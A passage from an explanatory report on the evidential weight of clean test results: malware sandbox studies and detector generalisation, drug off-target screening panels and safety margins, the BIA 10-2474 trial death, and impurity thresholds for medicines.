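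Küchler and colleagues also dropped files that did too little, requiring at least 50 meaningful system calls, such as disk or network operations, and at least 4,000 blocks of executed code. This removed about a tenth of the malicious files. The choice was reasonable for their question, since broken files would have blurred the results. But a clean verdict depends on the quietest runs, and the study did not measure how long an analyst would have to wait for the dropped files to act.

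The third reason is that the samples executed little of their code, typically between 10% and 40%. Malicious programs that ended within a minute had executed 18.8% on average, and those still running after 15 minutes had executed 26.4%. Harmless programs averaged 24%. These are estimates, because the researchers had to reconstruct the unexecuted code from the computer's memory. An analyst who clears a typical program after a quiet run has seen about a quarter of its blocks execute, whereas Ciubotariu's rule requires checking every one.

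### The same file on another machine

Changing the machine can reveal more than waiting longer. Alrawi and colleagues drew up guidelines from the 84 papers and tested them on 1,471 recent samples from eight malware families. They ran one sandbox with its default settings and set up another according to the guidelines, with 18 extra programs such as mail clients and messengers, 280 fake documents, saved passwords and a script that clicked the mouse. For each family, they knew which files, registry entries and other traces a working sample should leave.

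The prepared sandbox showed 1.6 times as much of the expected file activity as the other, about 4.5 times as much network and registry activity, and 11.3 times as many mutexes, small markers that malware often uses to avoid running twice. For one password stealer, AgentTesla, 47.5% of samples contacted a malicious address in the prepared sandbox and none did in the other. The two sandboxes were also different products, one commercial and one free, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference came from the preparation.

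For judging whether a file is clean, the better sandbox's results matter more than the ratio. All the samples were malware, yet the share that contacted a malicious address ranged from 95.5% for one family to 26.5% for Formbook. If an analyst thinks there is a 1% chance that a file is Formbook, and harmless files never contact such addresses, a run with no such contact lowers that chance only to about 0.74%.

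Avllazagaj and colleagues studied the same question without a sandbox. They used 7.6 million runs that an antivirus company recorded on 5.4 million customers' computers during 2018. The runs covered about 26,500 programs, each seen on at least ten machines, and the researchers later labelled 2,424 of the programs as malware. For half of the malware, each run in the quarter with the most actions had at least 59 more actions than any run in the quarter with the fewest, while the figure for harmless programs was 8. For at least half of the malware, 30% of the actions in one run did not appear on other machines.

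They also found that file names from a single run were enough, on average, to recognise 82% of a sample's runs on other machines. Three machines gave almost all the benefit of using more, though about seven were needed for file paths. Repeating the run on the same machine three or four weeks later also helped, but less than using a different machine. Timing could still matter a great deal for a single program. One cryptocurrency miner, for example, stopped dropping its mining files after 18 January 2018, so an analyst who first ran it in February would have missed them.

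These numbers come from work by Avllazagaj and colleagues on recognising known malware, for which any distinctive mark is enough. An analyst who wants to clear a file has to worry about the one harmful act that appears on few machines, and such acts take the longest to observe. The data also omit network activity, programs that did not end normally, and malware that the antivirus product had already blocked.

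### From the sandbox to real computers

Even when the program acts, the detector has to recognise what it did. Most published detectors are both trained and tested on sandbox traces. In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues tested how well such detectors work on runs from real computers. They used three existing types of classifier, sandbox traces of roughly 150,000 programs from two commercial sandboxes, and about a million of the real-world runs that Avllazagaj and colleagues had studied. They set each detector so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless programs.

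The table shows their results for the best of the three types. The last column was calculated for this report using Bayes' rule. It assumes that a program has a 4.7% chance of being malicious before the test, as in their real-world test set of about 400 malicious and 8,100 harmless programs.

| Trained on | Tested on | Malware caught | Chance that a program which passed is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
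| Sandbox runs | Sandbox runs | about 95% | 0.25% |
| Sandbox runs | Real computers | about 17% | 4.0% |
| Real computers | Real computers | about 49% | 2.5% |

On real computers, a pass from this kind of detector barely changes the risk, though someone relying on the first row would think it cut the risk to about a twentieth.

Kaya and colleagues traced part of the drop to the mix of programs tested. On a customer's computer, checks that need less computation run first and remove the easy cases, so the behavioural detector receives only the programs those checks could not classify. When the researchers reweighted the sandbox test to match the malware families found on real computers, the share of malware caught fell from 93% to 63%, even though the detector was still trained and tested in the sandbox.

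The rest of the drop came largely from the sandbox. The researchers found more than 100 details that indicated malware in one sandbox but not elsewhere. One file name appeared for 9% of the training programs in one sandbox, all of them malicious. On real computers it was rare, and every program that produced it was harmless. It probably came from software that the sandbox's operator had installed.

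The detectors had also learned to treat very short traces as a sign of malware, probably because malware that recognises a sandbox tends to stop early. A quiet sandbox run can therefore be weak evidence of malware. On real computers, short traces were no more likely to come from malware, so relying on them only made detection worse. Even in a sandbox, a short trace does not always indicate evasion. The harmless launcher for the game platform Roblox created a single log file in one of the sandboxes and stopped, probably because it could not reach the internet.

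The researchers tried several fixes, such as training the detector to give the same answer for the same program in different environments. Together, these raised the share of malware caught from 17% to 22% for detectors trained on data from sandboxes, and from 49% to 52% for detectors trained on data from real computers.

The data come from one company's customers in 2018 and include only about 900 malicious programs. A company with far more real-world runs would probably do better than 49%, though the gains from adding data were already modest. But the researchers picked their best models using the test data, which makes all the figures look somewhat better than they should. The result also covers only automatic detectors. A skilled person reading the same traces might recognise more, but would still be limited to what the program did in the sandbox.

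### Forcing the program down other paths

If harmful code doesn't run in the sandbox, an analyst can try to make it run. A program has many branches, points where it does one thing if a condition holds and another if it doesn't. An ordinary run takes one side of each branch it reaches. In 2007, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda proposed a way to explore the other sides, which they called multipath exploration.

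The tool tracks data that came from outside the program, such as the date, the contents of a file or a reply from a server. When a branch depends on such data, the tool saves a snapshot of the whole machine and lets the program continue. Later it returns to the snapshot, changes the data so that the program takes the other branch, and lets the program continue again. It must also change any values the program has already calculated from that data to match. If the tool changes the date but not the day of the week calculated from it, the program may crash or do something it would never do in reality.

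A related method, symbolic execution, treats the outside data as unknowns, as in algebra. The tool collects the conditions along a path through the program and uses a solver to find values that satisfy all of them. Brumley and colleagues applied this idea to malware triggers in 2008. If it works, the analyst learns the trigger, such as the date on which the program would start deleting files, without waiting for it to occur.

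Ordinary runs leave some 60% to 90% of the code unexecuted, so such methods have much code left to explore. Avllazagaj and colleagues think multipath exploration can replace running a program on many machines at many times, but they judge it too complex and slow for large-scale use. Küchler and colleagues reach the same conclusion about services that analyse malware in bulk.

Exploring every path can take too long because each independent branch doubles the number of paths. A program with one branch has two paths, a program with two independent branches in a row has four, and a program with 30 has 2^30, or more than a billion. At two minutes per path, running them all would take about 4,000 years. Snapshots save the tool from repeating the shared beginning of each path, but it must still run each path's separate ending. A loop can add another branch each time it repeats. And because no procedure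 can decide for every program whether it will stop, no tool is guaranteed to finish the search.

An analyst could instead require only that every block run at least once, which can take far fewer runs. With 30 independent branches in a row, two runs are enough, one that takes the first side every time and one that takes the second. But harm can depend on a combination of branches, or on the data that reach a block. In the dnsmasq backdoor, for example, the harm depended on who supplied the command, so a test could have executed every block without revealing anything wrong.

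Forcing code to run also makes harmless programs look more dangerous. A tool that tried every option of the Windows command prompt would soon run its file-deleting code, and someone would still have to judge whether that code was legitimate.

### Wording the claim

A quiet run supports only a narrow claim. The analyst can say, for example, that on a Windows 10 machine with certain programs installed and a simulated internet connection, the file changed no system settings and contacted no known malicious address within two minutes. To conclude that the file is harmless, the analyst also needs reasons to think that the run would have triggered any harmful behavior.

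Some of those reasons are easy to collect. Alrawi and colleagues advise first running known malware in the same sandbox and comparing its behaviour with what is expected. If the known malware also stays quiet, a quiet run by an unknown file is little evidence that the file is harmless. The analyst should also check that the file ran properly, since a crash is no evidence of good behaviour, and record the settings. Fewer than 40% of the papers that Alrawi and colleagues reviewed documented their settings.

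Running the file on more machines strengthens the claim, but slowly. The exact formula behind the rule of three applies here, with machines in place of patients. If a file stays quiet on three machines chosen at random, the analyst can be 95% confident only that it would misbehave on fewer than 63% of machines. If it stays quiet on seven, the larger of the two numbers that Avllazagaj and colleagues suggest, the limit falls to 35%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 machines.

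Even these limits are too generous if the test machines resemble one another more than customers' machines do. Kaya and colleagues compared traces of the ransomware WannaCry on a scale where 0 means practically identical. Traces from the same sandbox differed by 0.16 or less on average, and traces from different real computers by 0.44. Seven copies of one sandbox may therefore provide little more evidence than one machine.

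## What does a clean off-target panel say about a drug?

A clean result can be wrong even though a molecule, unlike malware, cannot evade a test. The testers may have left out the protein through which the drug causes harm, or tested it with too little of the drug.

### From one concentration to a curve

A laboratory usually starts by testing the new compound at a single concentration, commonly 10 micromolar, in a series of assays, each built around one protein. Each assay measures how far the compound changes the protein's activity or displaces another molecule that normally binds there. A change of more than 50% counts as a hit. The laboratory then tests each hit at several concentrations and draws a curve through the results. It usually summarizes the curve with the AC50, the concentration that produces half of the maximal effect, so a low AC50 means a potent drug.

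Screening at one concentration first saves a great deal of work. A panel of 44 assays needs 44 measurements at one concentration and 352 at eight, before any repeats. Sutherland and colleagues, whose database comes from the drug company Novartis, skipped this step and measured every drug at eight or more concentrations, an approach they call unusual. They started at 10 or 30 micromolar and diluted roughly threefold each time.

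In the simplest case, where one drug molecule binds to one site, the effect at a concentration C is

effect = C / (C + AC50)

At 10 micromolar, a drug with an AC50 of 10 micromolar therefore has a 50% effect. A drug with an AC50 of 15 micromolar has a 40% effect and passes. So a clean first test means roughly that the AC50 is above 10 micromolar. Whether that is reassuring depends on how much of the drug reaches the patient's tissues.

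Hits are common. Reaction Biology (2026), a testing company, reported in a poster that 17 of 20 drugs had an effect of more than 50% on at least one protein in its 44-target panel. Some of those hits may have been on the proteins the drugs were meant to act on. Hits also occur by chance. If each of 44 independent assays gave a false hit for 1% of harmless compounds, about 36% of those compounds would have at least one. A company that dropped every compound with a hit would have few drugs left, so pharmacologists treat a hit as a reason to look further.

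A binding assay shows that a drug attaches to a receptor but not whether it activates or blocks the receptor, and these effects can cause different harms. For example, drugs that activate the alpha-1A adrenergic receptor can disturb the heart's rhythm, while drugs that block it can make blood pressure drop when the patient stands up. Functional assays can distinguish the two because they measure what happens after binding, but Sutherland and colleagues found that functional assay results varied more between sources.

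Two laboratories can disagree about whether a drug is active. Sutherland and colleagues compared their measurements with ChEMBL, a public database of published results. When a drug had an AC50 of 10 micromolar or more in the Novartis assays and ChEMBL also had a value, the ChEMBL value was below 10 micromolar in 66% of cases. They suspect publication bias, since scientists publish hits more readily than clean results. If so, the literature is a poor source of evidence that a drug does not bind to something.

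### What is on a panel

In 2012, researchers from AstraZeneca, GlaxoSmithKline, Novartis and Pfizer proposed a panel of 44 targets, now often called Bowes-44 after the paper's first author. Maciag and Karamyan (2025), in *The Missing Enzymes*, break it down as follows:

| Type of protein | Number on the panel |
|---|---|
| Membrane receptors | 24 |
| Ion channels | 8 |
| Enzymes other than kinases | 6 |
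| Neurotransmitter transporters | 3 |
| Nuclear hormone receptors | 2 |
| Kinases | 1 |

Later panels are mostly larger. In the studies that Maciag and Karamyan reviewed, drug companies screened against 30 to more than 250 targets, about 80 on average. For *The state of the art in secondary pharmacology*, Brennan, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 18 companies and found that such screening has become standard practice, though the panels may differ substantially. The largest change since 2012 is in kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on and off. The panel developed from the survey includes 20 of them.

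Regulators leave most of the choice of assays to drug companies. According to Maciag and Karamyan, the only assay that both the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency require is for the heart channel hERG. A drug that acts on the brain must also be tested on receptors and transporters linked to abuse. In *The Translational Value of Secondary Pharmacology Binding Assays for Nonclinical Findings*, FDA researchers Rodas, Snyder and Racz note that guidance on the other assays is lacking. Brennan and colleagues report that regulators still increasingly ask for data from them.

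### Terfenadine and fenfluramine

Two of the best-known targets owe their place on panels to drugs that had already harmed patients.

Terfenadine was an antihistamine for hay fever that, unlike older ones, did not make people drowsy. It went on sale in the United States in 1985. Over the next few years doctors reported a dangerous disturbance of heart rhythm, torsade de pointes, in some patients taking it, many of whom were also taking the antifungal ketoconazole or the antibiotic erythromycin. A liver enzyme normally converts almost all terfenadine into fexofenadine before it reaches the rest of the body, but ketoconazole and erythromycin block that enzyme, so terfenadine builds up in the blood. In the mid-1990s researchers showed that terfenadine blocks hERG, a channel through which potassium leaves heart muscle cells so that they can reset after each beat. Terfenadine left the US market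 in 1998 and was replaced by fexofenadine, which has little effect on the channel. In 2005 an international guideline made hERG testing a routine part of drug development.

A hERG assay would have flagged terfenadine, but its effect on most patients would have been harder to predict because very little of the unchanged drug reached their blood. The danger was to patients whose livers could not clear it, so a tester who used only the concentration in healthy volunteers would have badly underestimated the risk. Sutherland and colleagues say that nearly all antihistamines of this type, or the substances the body makes from them, act on hERG to some degree, and that other medicines can worsen the effect by slowing their removal from the body.

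Fenfluramine suppressed appetite. It had been on the US market since 1973, and in the 1990s doctors often prescribed it together with another diet drug, phentermine. In 1997 doctors at the Mayo Clinic and elsewhere described 24 women who had taken the combination and had damaged heart valves, and the manufacturer withdrew fenfluramine that September. Only afterwards, in 2000, did researchers trace the damage to the serotonin receptor 5-HT2B. When something activates this receptor on valve cells for long enough, the cells multiply and the valve thickens. The main culprit was norfenfluramine, which the body makes from fenfluramine, so a panel that tested only the drug as sold could have understated the danger. (Impurities left over from manufacture raise a separate problem, for which regulators have separate thresholds.)

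Fenfluramine had been in use for 24 years by then. Valve damage develops slowly and often causes no symptoms at first, so doctors had little reason to connect it with a diet pill. The lack of complaints was therefore weak evidence that the drug was safe, as it was for the SolarWinds software.

Both assays now protect well against a repeat of the same accident. They also show that a protein tends to be added to a panel only after someone learns it is dangerous, and in these two cases people learned it from harm to patients.

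### Working out a safety margin

Pharmacologists calculate a safety margin for each hit on a panel by dividing its AC50 by the drug's highest free concentration in patients. Only the free part counts, because molecules attached to proteins in the blood cannot easily bind to anything else. Sutherland and colleagues calculated the free concentration by multiplying the total peak concentration at the highest approved dose by the unbound fraction. For heavily bound drugs, a small error in that fraction can change the margin a lot. If a drug thought to be 99% bound is actually 98% bound, twice as much is free and the margin is half as large.

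The cancer drug sunitinib has a free peak concentration of 0.0063 micromolar, so an off-target with an AC50 of 1 micromolar has a margin of about 160. By the formula above, the drug would produce less than 1% of its maximal effect there. Sutherland and colleagues treated margins of 10 or less as potentially relevant to patients. For sunitinib, that means an AC50 of 0.063 micromolar or less, and none of its off-targets had one that low.

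The antibiotic cefepime has a free peak of 260 micromolar. At that concentration, an off-target with an AC50 of 30 micromolar would show about 90% of the maximal effect, and its margin would be 0.12. To establish a margin above 10, the laboratory would have had to test cefepime at up to 2,600 micromolar, but most of the Novartis assays stopped at 10 or 30. A first-pass test at 10 micromolar would have found no off-target activity for cefepime and many off-target activities for sunitinib. The researchers did not show that any of the six weak activities they found for cefepime causes harm. But the assays do not rule out a serious effect in patients through the proteins on which cefepime had no measurable effect.

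Most drugs lie between these two. Among the activities that Sutherland and colleagues could compare with patients' exposure, the median margin was 2.4 for intended targets, 80 for off-targets already in the databases and 353 for newly found ones. Most off-target activity in a dish probably never shows up in a patient. One exception is the antidepressant nefazodone, which had 23 off-target activities with margins of 10 or less.

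An activity with a margin above 10 may still matter, however. Of 429 activities on intended targets, through which approved drugs are thought to work, 28% had margins above 10 and 12% had margins above 50. Some drugs may reach higher concentrations in a tissue than in the blood, and some may need to occupy only a small share of a protein to have an effect. The same is presumably true of off-targets. As a rough test of the method, these figures give a cut-off of 10 a sensitivity of about 72%, and a cut-off of 50 about 88%, for activities strong enough to matter.

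### Do hits predict side effects?

A margin is useful only if the protein is linked to a side effect. To check each of the 719 published links, Sutherland and colleagues compared drugs that have the side effect with drugs that do not, using drug labels and side-effect reports sent to the FDA. They counted a link as significant if the difference would arise by chance at most one time in a thousand and potency separated the two groups reasonably well.

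By that standard, 64% of the links had no statistical support, but the results varied widely by protein. All 15 links for the alpha-1A adrenergic receptor were significant, as were all 20 for one serotonin receptor and 30 of 34 for a receptor involved in dry mouth and blurred vision. Several other proteins had no significant links.

Sutherland and colleagues built a statistical model to estimate which links between proteins and side effects their data could have confirmed. The model estimated that 90% of the unsupported links would probably have failed even if they were real. The data should have been good enough to confirm the other 45 if they were real, and these include links between heart failure and the activation of three receptors. A clean result on a protein in one of these 45 links may be weak evidence about the side effect linked to it.

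The researchers also expected safety margins to predict side effects better than raw AC50 values, since margins account for how much drug patients receive. But more links were significant with raw AC50 values, and even where both measures worked, the AC50 usually separated the drugs better.

This is a problem for anyone who relies on margins, but there are reasons not to abandon them. The researchers had free concentrations for only about half of their drugs, and some of those came from mixed sources. Errors in the concentrations would make the margins less accurate without affecting the AC50 values. The side-effect data are also crude, because the drug-label source generally does not record how often a side effect occurs or how severe it is. And some of the links that the AC50 supports may be misleading. A drug that binds tightly to one receptor often binds to related receptors as well,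 so a harmless receptor can appear to cause a side effect that a related one causes. Sutherland and colleagues found that links supported by margins were more common where the drugs were acting on their intended targets, which suggests that those links are more plausible.

Despite this result, exposure matters when judging a particular drug. Cefepime's 260 micromolar concentration would matter whatever the average over a thousand drugs. But the result does show that a margin calculated to two digits can depend on inputs too rough to rank drugs correctly. In early development, nobody has measured the human concentration yet, so the margin also depends on a forecast.

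Even for hERG, where the evidence is strongest, a clean result does not rule out the side effect. Several drugs with a hERG AC50 above 10 micromolar, including the antipsychotics olanzapine and quetiapine, are still listed in the side-effect databases as prolonging the QT interval, the part of the heartbeat that hERG block lengthens. These drugs act strongly on other receptors, but the role of those receptors in QT prolongation is controversial. Some of the reports may also be wrong, because patients often take other medicines at the same time.

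### Proteins that nobody tests

Sutherland and colleagues could check only proteins for which they had assays. To find out what laboratories leave out, Maciag and Karamyan looked through 3,849 articles in two pharmacology journals and selected 85 in which researchers had screened a new compound against at least 30 targets. Enzymes other than kinases made up 11% of the targets screened, and 22% of the studies included none. Yet these enzymes are the intended targets of 23% of FDA-approved small-molecule drugs, and an Amgen study that Maciag and Karamyan cite linked them to about 23% of adverse effects.

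Maciag and Karamyan study enzymes and want more of them on panels, so a reader might discount their conclusion a little, but their counts are harder to dismiss. Of the studies that tested any enzymes, only a third tested angiotensin-converting enzyme, though blocking it can cause angioedema, a swelling that may close the airway. About a tenth tested neprilysin, and blocking that enzyme carries a similar risk.

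The six enzymes on the Bowes panel were also the six that laboratories tested most often. One reason may be that a single company, Eurofins, ran close to 70% of the screens, and one of its standard panels is identical to Bowes-44. Using the same panel makes results easy to compare, but if ten companies run it on ten similar compounds, all ten will miss a harm that works through a protein not on the panel.

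Laboratories can't practically add every protein to a panel. The average company panel in the review had 12 enzymes and the average academic one had 4, probably because of differences in money as well as the stage of the work. Companies also have to decide which proteins are worth adding. Phosphodiesterase 10, which Maciag and Karamyan suggest as a candidate, gave hits for 17% of compounds in the industry survey and 6% in FDA records. HMG-CoA reductase, the enzyme that statins block, gave hits for 1% or fewer, so a laboratory would have to test at least a hundred compounds on average to find one hit.

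In *Safetyome and specialized panels for over 3,000 phenotypes*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Johnson & Johnson tried to make the choice of proteins more systematic. They combined seven databases on human genetics with two on drugs, reasoning that if people with a faulty gene have a heart defect, for example, a drug that interferes with the gene's protein may also harm the heart. This gave them about 11,700 proteins with possible links to harm in 22 organ systems. They then picked a core of 500 based on how each protein is distributed among tissues and how similar it is across species.

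Panels today typically have about 70 to 200 targets, so 500 would be a large step, but it would still leave out more than 95% of the proteins on the researchers' own list. They checked the list against a separate database of genes and diseases and found that up to 78% of the disease categories matched, though they acknowledge that the database may share sources with their list. The check also doesn't measure how many harmful drugs a 500-protein panel would catch, which a company would need to know before trusting a clean result.

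### Measuring what a panel misses

Researchers can measure a panel's sensitivity directly by running it on drugs already known to be harmful. Albert, Skinner and colleagues (2025) ran Eurofins' 47-target panel on 52 compounds that companies had discontinued for safety reasons between 2001 and 2021. Two of the researchers report in *Using secondary pharmacology panels to predict clinical safety risks* (Albert and Jahic, 2025) that "several" compounds were active at targets linked to the harm that had ended their development, such as hERG for heart problems.

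"Several" out of 52 is too vague to put into Bayes' rule. If it meant ten, the panel's sensitivity would be 19%, and if it meant 25, it would be 48%. Even an exact count would be hard to interpret. The companies had probably screened many of these compounds before giving them to patients, and removing the harms that a panel finds easily would make the panel look worse than it is. On the other hand, the researchers knew what harm each compound had done before they looked for a matching target. With 47 proteins, each linked to several side effects, some matches are likely by coincidence, which would make the panel look better than it is. Eurofins also has a financial interest in the result because it sells the panel.

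Middleton, Reynolds and colleagues at the consumer-goods company Unilever set up a fairer, though small, test in *Are Non-animal Systemic Safety Assessments Protective?* (2022). They wanted to know whether laboratory and computer methods could replace animal tests in deciding whether an ingredient is safe for consumers. They looked for the lowest concentration at which a chemical has any noticeable biological effect and compared it with the concentration people would have in their blood, without trying to predict particular harms.

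They used three sets of laboratory tests. One was a panel of proteins like those above. Another measured signs of stress in cells. The third, transcriptomics, measured changes in the activity of thousands of genes in three human cell lines, to pick up effects the other two might miss. They then calculated a bioactivity exposure ratio by dividing the lowest concentration at which any test found an effect by the predicted peak concentration in the blood. For example, if the first effect appears at 5 micromolar and the predicted peak is 0.05 micromolar, the ratio is 100. A computer model predicted the peak and estimated the uncertainty of that prediction.

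They tested whether the method could tell low-risk uses from high-risk ones, using 24 uses of ten chemicals with known safety records. Caffeine counted as low risk in the diet or in shampoo and as high risk in an overdose of more than 10 grams. The diabetes drug rosiglitazone counted as high risk even at 2 milligrams a day, because a dose that works as a medicine is not acceptable in a body lotion. When the ratio was too low to clear a use, the researchers called the risk "uncertain" and would have sent it for further tests.

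In the best result, the method cleared 9 of 13 low-risk uses and none of the 5 high-risk ones. That is encouraging, but five cases are very few. By the exact formula behind the rule of three, catching all five shows with 95% confidence only that the sensitivity is above about 55%. The five uses also involve at most four chemicals, so they are not fully independent. The researchers acknowledge that they chose their thresholds using the same data, and they describe the study as a pilot to set up a rule that they would then test on a much larger set of chemicals.

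Still, a panel can catch a harm only if somebody has listed the protein behind it, whereas this design looks for changes in gene activity, which can reveal an effect through a protein nobody thought of. That breadth also makes harmless uses harder to clear, and the method could not clear four of the thirteen. It would be a poor way to judge most medicines, which are supposed to have biological effects at the doses patients take.

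### The BIA 10-2474 trial

In January 2016, a drug that had shown no serious problems in earlier volunteers killed a man in Rennes, France.

The drug, BIA 10-2474, came from the Portuguese company Bial. It blocks fatty acid amide hydrolase (FAAH), an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like substance the body makes. Bial hoped that raising anandamide levels would relieve pain without the side effects of cannabis. Other companies had already tested FAAH inhibitors in people.

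The trial was a phase 1 study, in which healthy volunteers receive rising doses of a drug so that researchers can check its safety. The clinical report, *Acute Neurologic Disorder from an Inhibitor of Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase* (Kerbrat, Ferré and colleagues, 2016), states that 84 volunteers had already taken the drug without a severe adverse event. Some had received single doses of 0.25 to 100 milligrams, and others had taken 2.5 to 20 milligrams a day for ten days.

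In the next group of eight people, six took 50 milligrams a day and two took a placebo, according to HealthDay's *Severe Neurologic Disorder With Administration of BIA 10-2474* (2016). Volunteers began to fall ill on the fifth day. Four of the six who received the drug later allowed the doctors to publish their data, and three of those four had developed a neurological illness that worsened quickly. They could not coordinate their movements and had memory problems, and brain scans showed damage to the hippocampi, which are important for memory, and to the pons, a part of the brainstem. One of the three became brain-dead and later died. BioCentury's *One volunteer brain-dead in Bial trial* (2016) reported that all six were in hospital and that the trial had stopped. *Activity-based protein profiling reveals off-target proteins of the FAAH inhibitor BIA 10-2474*, by van Esbroeck, Janssen and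 colleagues, reports that four people had mild to severe symptoms besides the man who died.

By the rule of three, 84 people without a severe event put the upper bound on its rate at about 3.6%, but only for the doses those people had taken. Some had taken 100 milligrams once and others 20 milligrams a day for ten days, but none had taken 50 milligrams repeatedly, as the volunteers who later fell ill did. Those volunteers had taken about 250 milligrams in total over five days, not much more than the 200 milligrams that had caused no severe event over ten. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* (Karakunnel, Bui and colleagues, 2018) describes a possible threshold effect that the earlier data had given no reason to expect. Chemistry World's *Unpicking a clinical trial death* notes that animal studies had not revealed it either.

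van Esbroeck and colleagues considered three explanations. The first was a mistake in making the drug or running the trial, which the French authorities dismissed. The second was that blocking FAAH is itself dangerous at high doses. This is hard to square with experience of other FAAH inhibitors, in particular Pfizer's PF-04457845, which had been through phase 1 and phase 2 trials without such effects. The FDA reviewed the class and concluded in August 2016, as BioCentury reported, that BIA 10-2474 had a "unique toxicity" that did not extend to the others. Later trials agree. Couttas, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, list a trial in which 112 people with cannabis use disorder were assigned to PF-04457845. The two serious adverse events in that group were a bowel obstruction and the removal of an abscess.

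The third explanation was an off-target effect, and little or no information was available on what else BIA 10-2474 bound to. van Esbroeck and colleagues first tested BIA 10-2474 and PF-04457845 against the most obvious candidates, the other proteins that handle the body's cannabis-like substances and a family of ion channels that respond to them. Neither compound interacted with any of these. A specialist who chose a short panel based on the drug's purpose would have found BIA 10-2474 clean.

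### Profiling a whole family of enzymes

The researchers then used activity-based protein profiling, which tests a whole family of enzymes at once inside cells. FAAH belongs to the serine hydrolases, enzymes that split other molecules using a reactive spot called a serine. In most of these enzymes, a chemical probe can attach permanently to this spot, but not if a drug already occupies it.

The researchers treated human cancer cells with one of the drugs, broke the cells open and added the probe, which carried a tag for pulling out every enzyme it had attached to. A mass spectrometer then identified the enzymes and measured the amount of each. The researchers had grown one batch of cells on heavier forms of certain amino acids so that the spectrometer could tell treated from untreated cells in a single measurement. They counted an enzyme as a target of the drug if the probe had attached to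 it less than half as often in treated cells as in untreated ones.

The measurement covered about 60 serine hydrolases. PF-04457845 blocked FAAH and one close relative, FAAH2. At higher concentrations BIA 10-2474 also blocked several enzymes that process fats, including ABHD6 and PNPLA6, and some that break down drugs, including CES2.

The researchers then measured each drug's potency against individual enzymes in intact cells. They say that 50 micromolar is about 20 times the peak concentration of BIA 10-2474 in the trial, and that 1 micromolar is 20 times the peak for PF-04457845 in people, so the peaks are about 2.5 and 0.05 micromolar. Dividing the measured potencies by these peaks gives rough safety margins. If the peaks include drug bound to blood proteins, the true margins are larger.

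| Enzyme | BIA 10-2474: concentration that halves activity (micromolar) | Rough margin | PF-04457845: concentration that halves activity (micromolar) | Rough margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAAH (intended target) | 0.049 | 0.02 | 0.011 | 0.2 |
| ABHD6 | 0.081 | 0.03 | above 10 | above 200 |
| FAAH2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 12 |
| CES2 | 2.0 | 0.8 | above 10 | above 200 |
| PNPLA6 | 11 | 4.4 | above 50 | above 1,000 |

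BIA 10-2474 was almost as potent against ABHD6 as against its intended target, FAAH. People fell ill at doses 10 to 50 times higher than the dose needed to block FAAH, so the drug could easily have acted on targets it inhibits less strongly. Human ABHD6 and CES2 were more sensitive to it than the mouse versions, which may partly explain why animal studies did not predict the harm.

In lab-grown human nerve cells, the drug changed the levels of 54 of the 161 fats measured. PF-04457845, also tested at 20 times its peak concentration in people, mainly raised levels of the substances that FAAH normally breaks down. Inherited faults in PNPLA6 cause degeneration of the nervous system, and some organophosphate poisons damage nerves by blocking the same enzyme.

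This evidence makes it plausible, but does not prove, that an off-target effect caused the illness. van Esbroeck and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether any of the enzymes they found was responsible, and that the drug may have acted on other proteins that it does not bind permanently. Nobody has shown that blocking these enzymes to the same degree produces the same brain damage. Of the five in the table, PNPLA6 has the best-known link to nerve damage but the weakest response to the drug. In 2018, Karakunnel and colleagues also described the off-target enzymes as a possible cause and said the definitive cause was undetermined.

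A standard panel would have missed the suspected fat-processing enzymes, because none of them is on Bowes-44. ABHD6, CES2 and PNPLA6 are also absent from the 131 enzymes that Maciag and Karamyan found across all the screens they reviewed.

Adding them might not have been enough, because the test conditions also mattered. When van Esbroeck and colleagues tested BIA 10-2474 on FAAH in broken-up cells, halving the enzyme's activity took 7.5 micromolar, about 150 times as much as in living cells. In a first-pass assay on broken-up cells at 10 micromolar, the drug would have inhibited FAAH, its intended target, by about 57%, barely enough to count as a hit. The researchers suggest that the drug may accumulate inside living cells. They also exposed the living cells for four hours and the broken ones for only 30 minutes, and a drug that attaches permanently blocks more of the enzyme over time. The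 clinical report calls BIA 10-2474 a reversible inhibitor, but van Esbroeck and colleagues found strong evidence that it is irreversible. An enzyme blocked by an irreversible drug stays disabled until the cell replaces it, so the effect can build up with each dose, and a safety margin based on peak concentration can understate the effect after several days.

Profiling misses different things than a panel does. The probe attaches only to enzymes with the right kind of reactive spot, so it cannot show whether a drug blocks hERG or activates 5-HT2B. In this experiment it covered about 60 proteins, although the method is often called proteome-wide, meaning that it covers all of a cell's proteins. It can find an enzyme only in cells that make it, so the researchers chose a colon cancer line that makes many serine hydrolases. In samples of human brain tissue, where BIA 10-2474 was weakly active,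 they could confirm only FAAH and ABHD6 as targets. Profiling may also miss targets that a drug binds loosely, because the drug can come off before the probe has finished attaching.

A hit in profiling also doesn't come with a known side effect, as a hit on hERG does. PF-04457845 also blocked FAAH2, and no comparable illness followed. If Bial had profiled BIA 10-2474 before the trial and found that it blocked ABHD6, someone would have had to decide whether that was a reason to stop, with no record of what blocking ABHD6 does to people.

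## When may an unidentified substance stay in a medicine?

Pharmacologists who run a panel know which molecule they are testing, but a tablet also contains traces of other substances. Some are left over from making the drug, and others form when the drug breaks down in storage or reacts with the tablet's other ingredients or its packaging. Regulators call these substances impurities and let some stay in a medicine even though nobody has identified them.

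Chemists usually find impurities by chromatography. They dissolve the tablet and push the solution through a packed column, which holds some substances back longer than others. As each substance comes out, a detector records a peak on a chart called a chromatogram. The timing of the peak helps chemists tell one substance from another, and its size indicates the amount. Neither gives the chemical structure. Chemists need other instruments to determine that, and often a purified sample, which can be hard to obtain when the substance makes up 0.2% of a tablet.

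Regulators and drug companies agree on common rules through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Its guideline Q3B(R2), published in the US as FDA's *Q3B(R2) Impurities in New Drug Products* (2006), covers degradation products, which are impurities that form from the drug itself. It does not cover biological or herbal products, or medicines still in clinical trials. In the United States the guideline is a recommendation, so a company may propose and justify a different approach.

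### Thresholds that rise with the dose

A company should report any degradation product above the reporting threshold. Above the identification threshold, it should also determine the chemical structure. Above the qualification threshold, it should also have data establishing that the degradation product is safe at that level. Most identification and qualification thresholds are given both as a percentage of the drug and as a total daily intake, and the lower of the two applies. The table shows the resulting limits for six daily doses, calculated here from the official thresholds.

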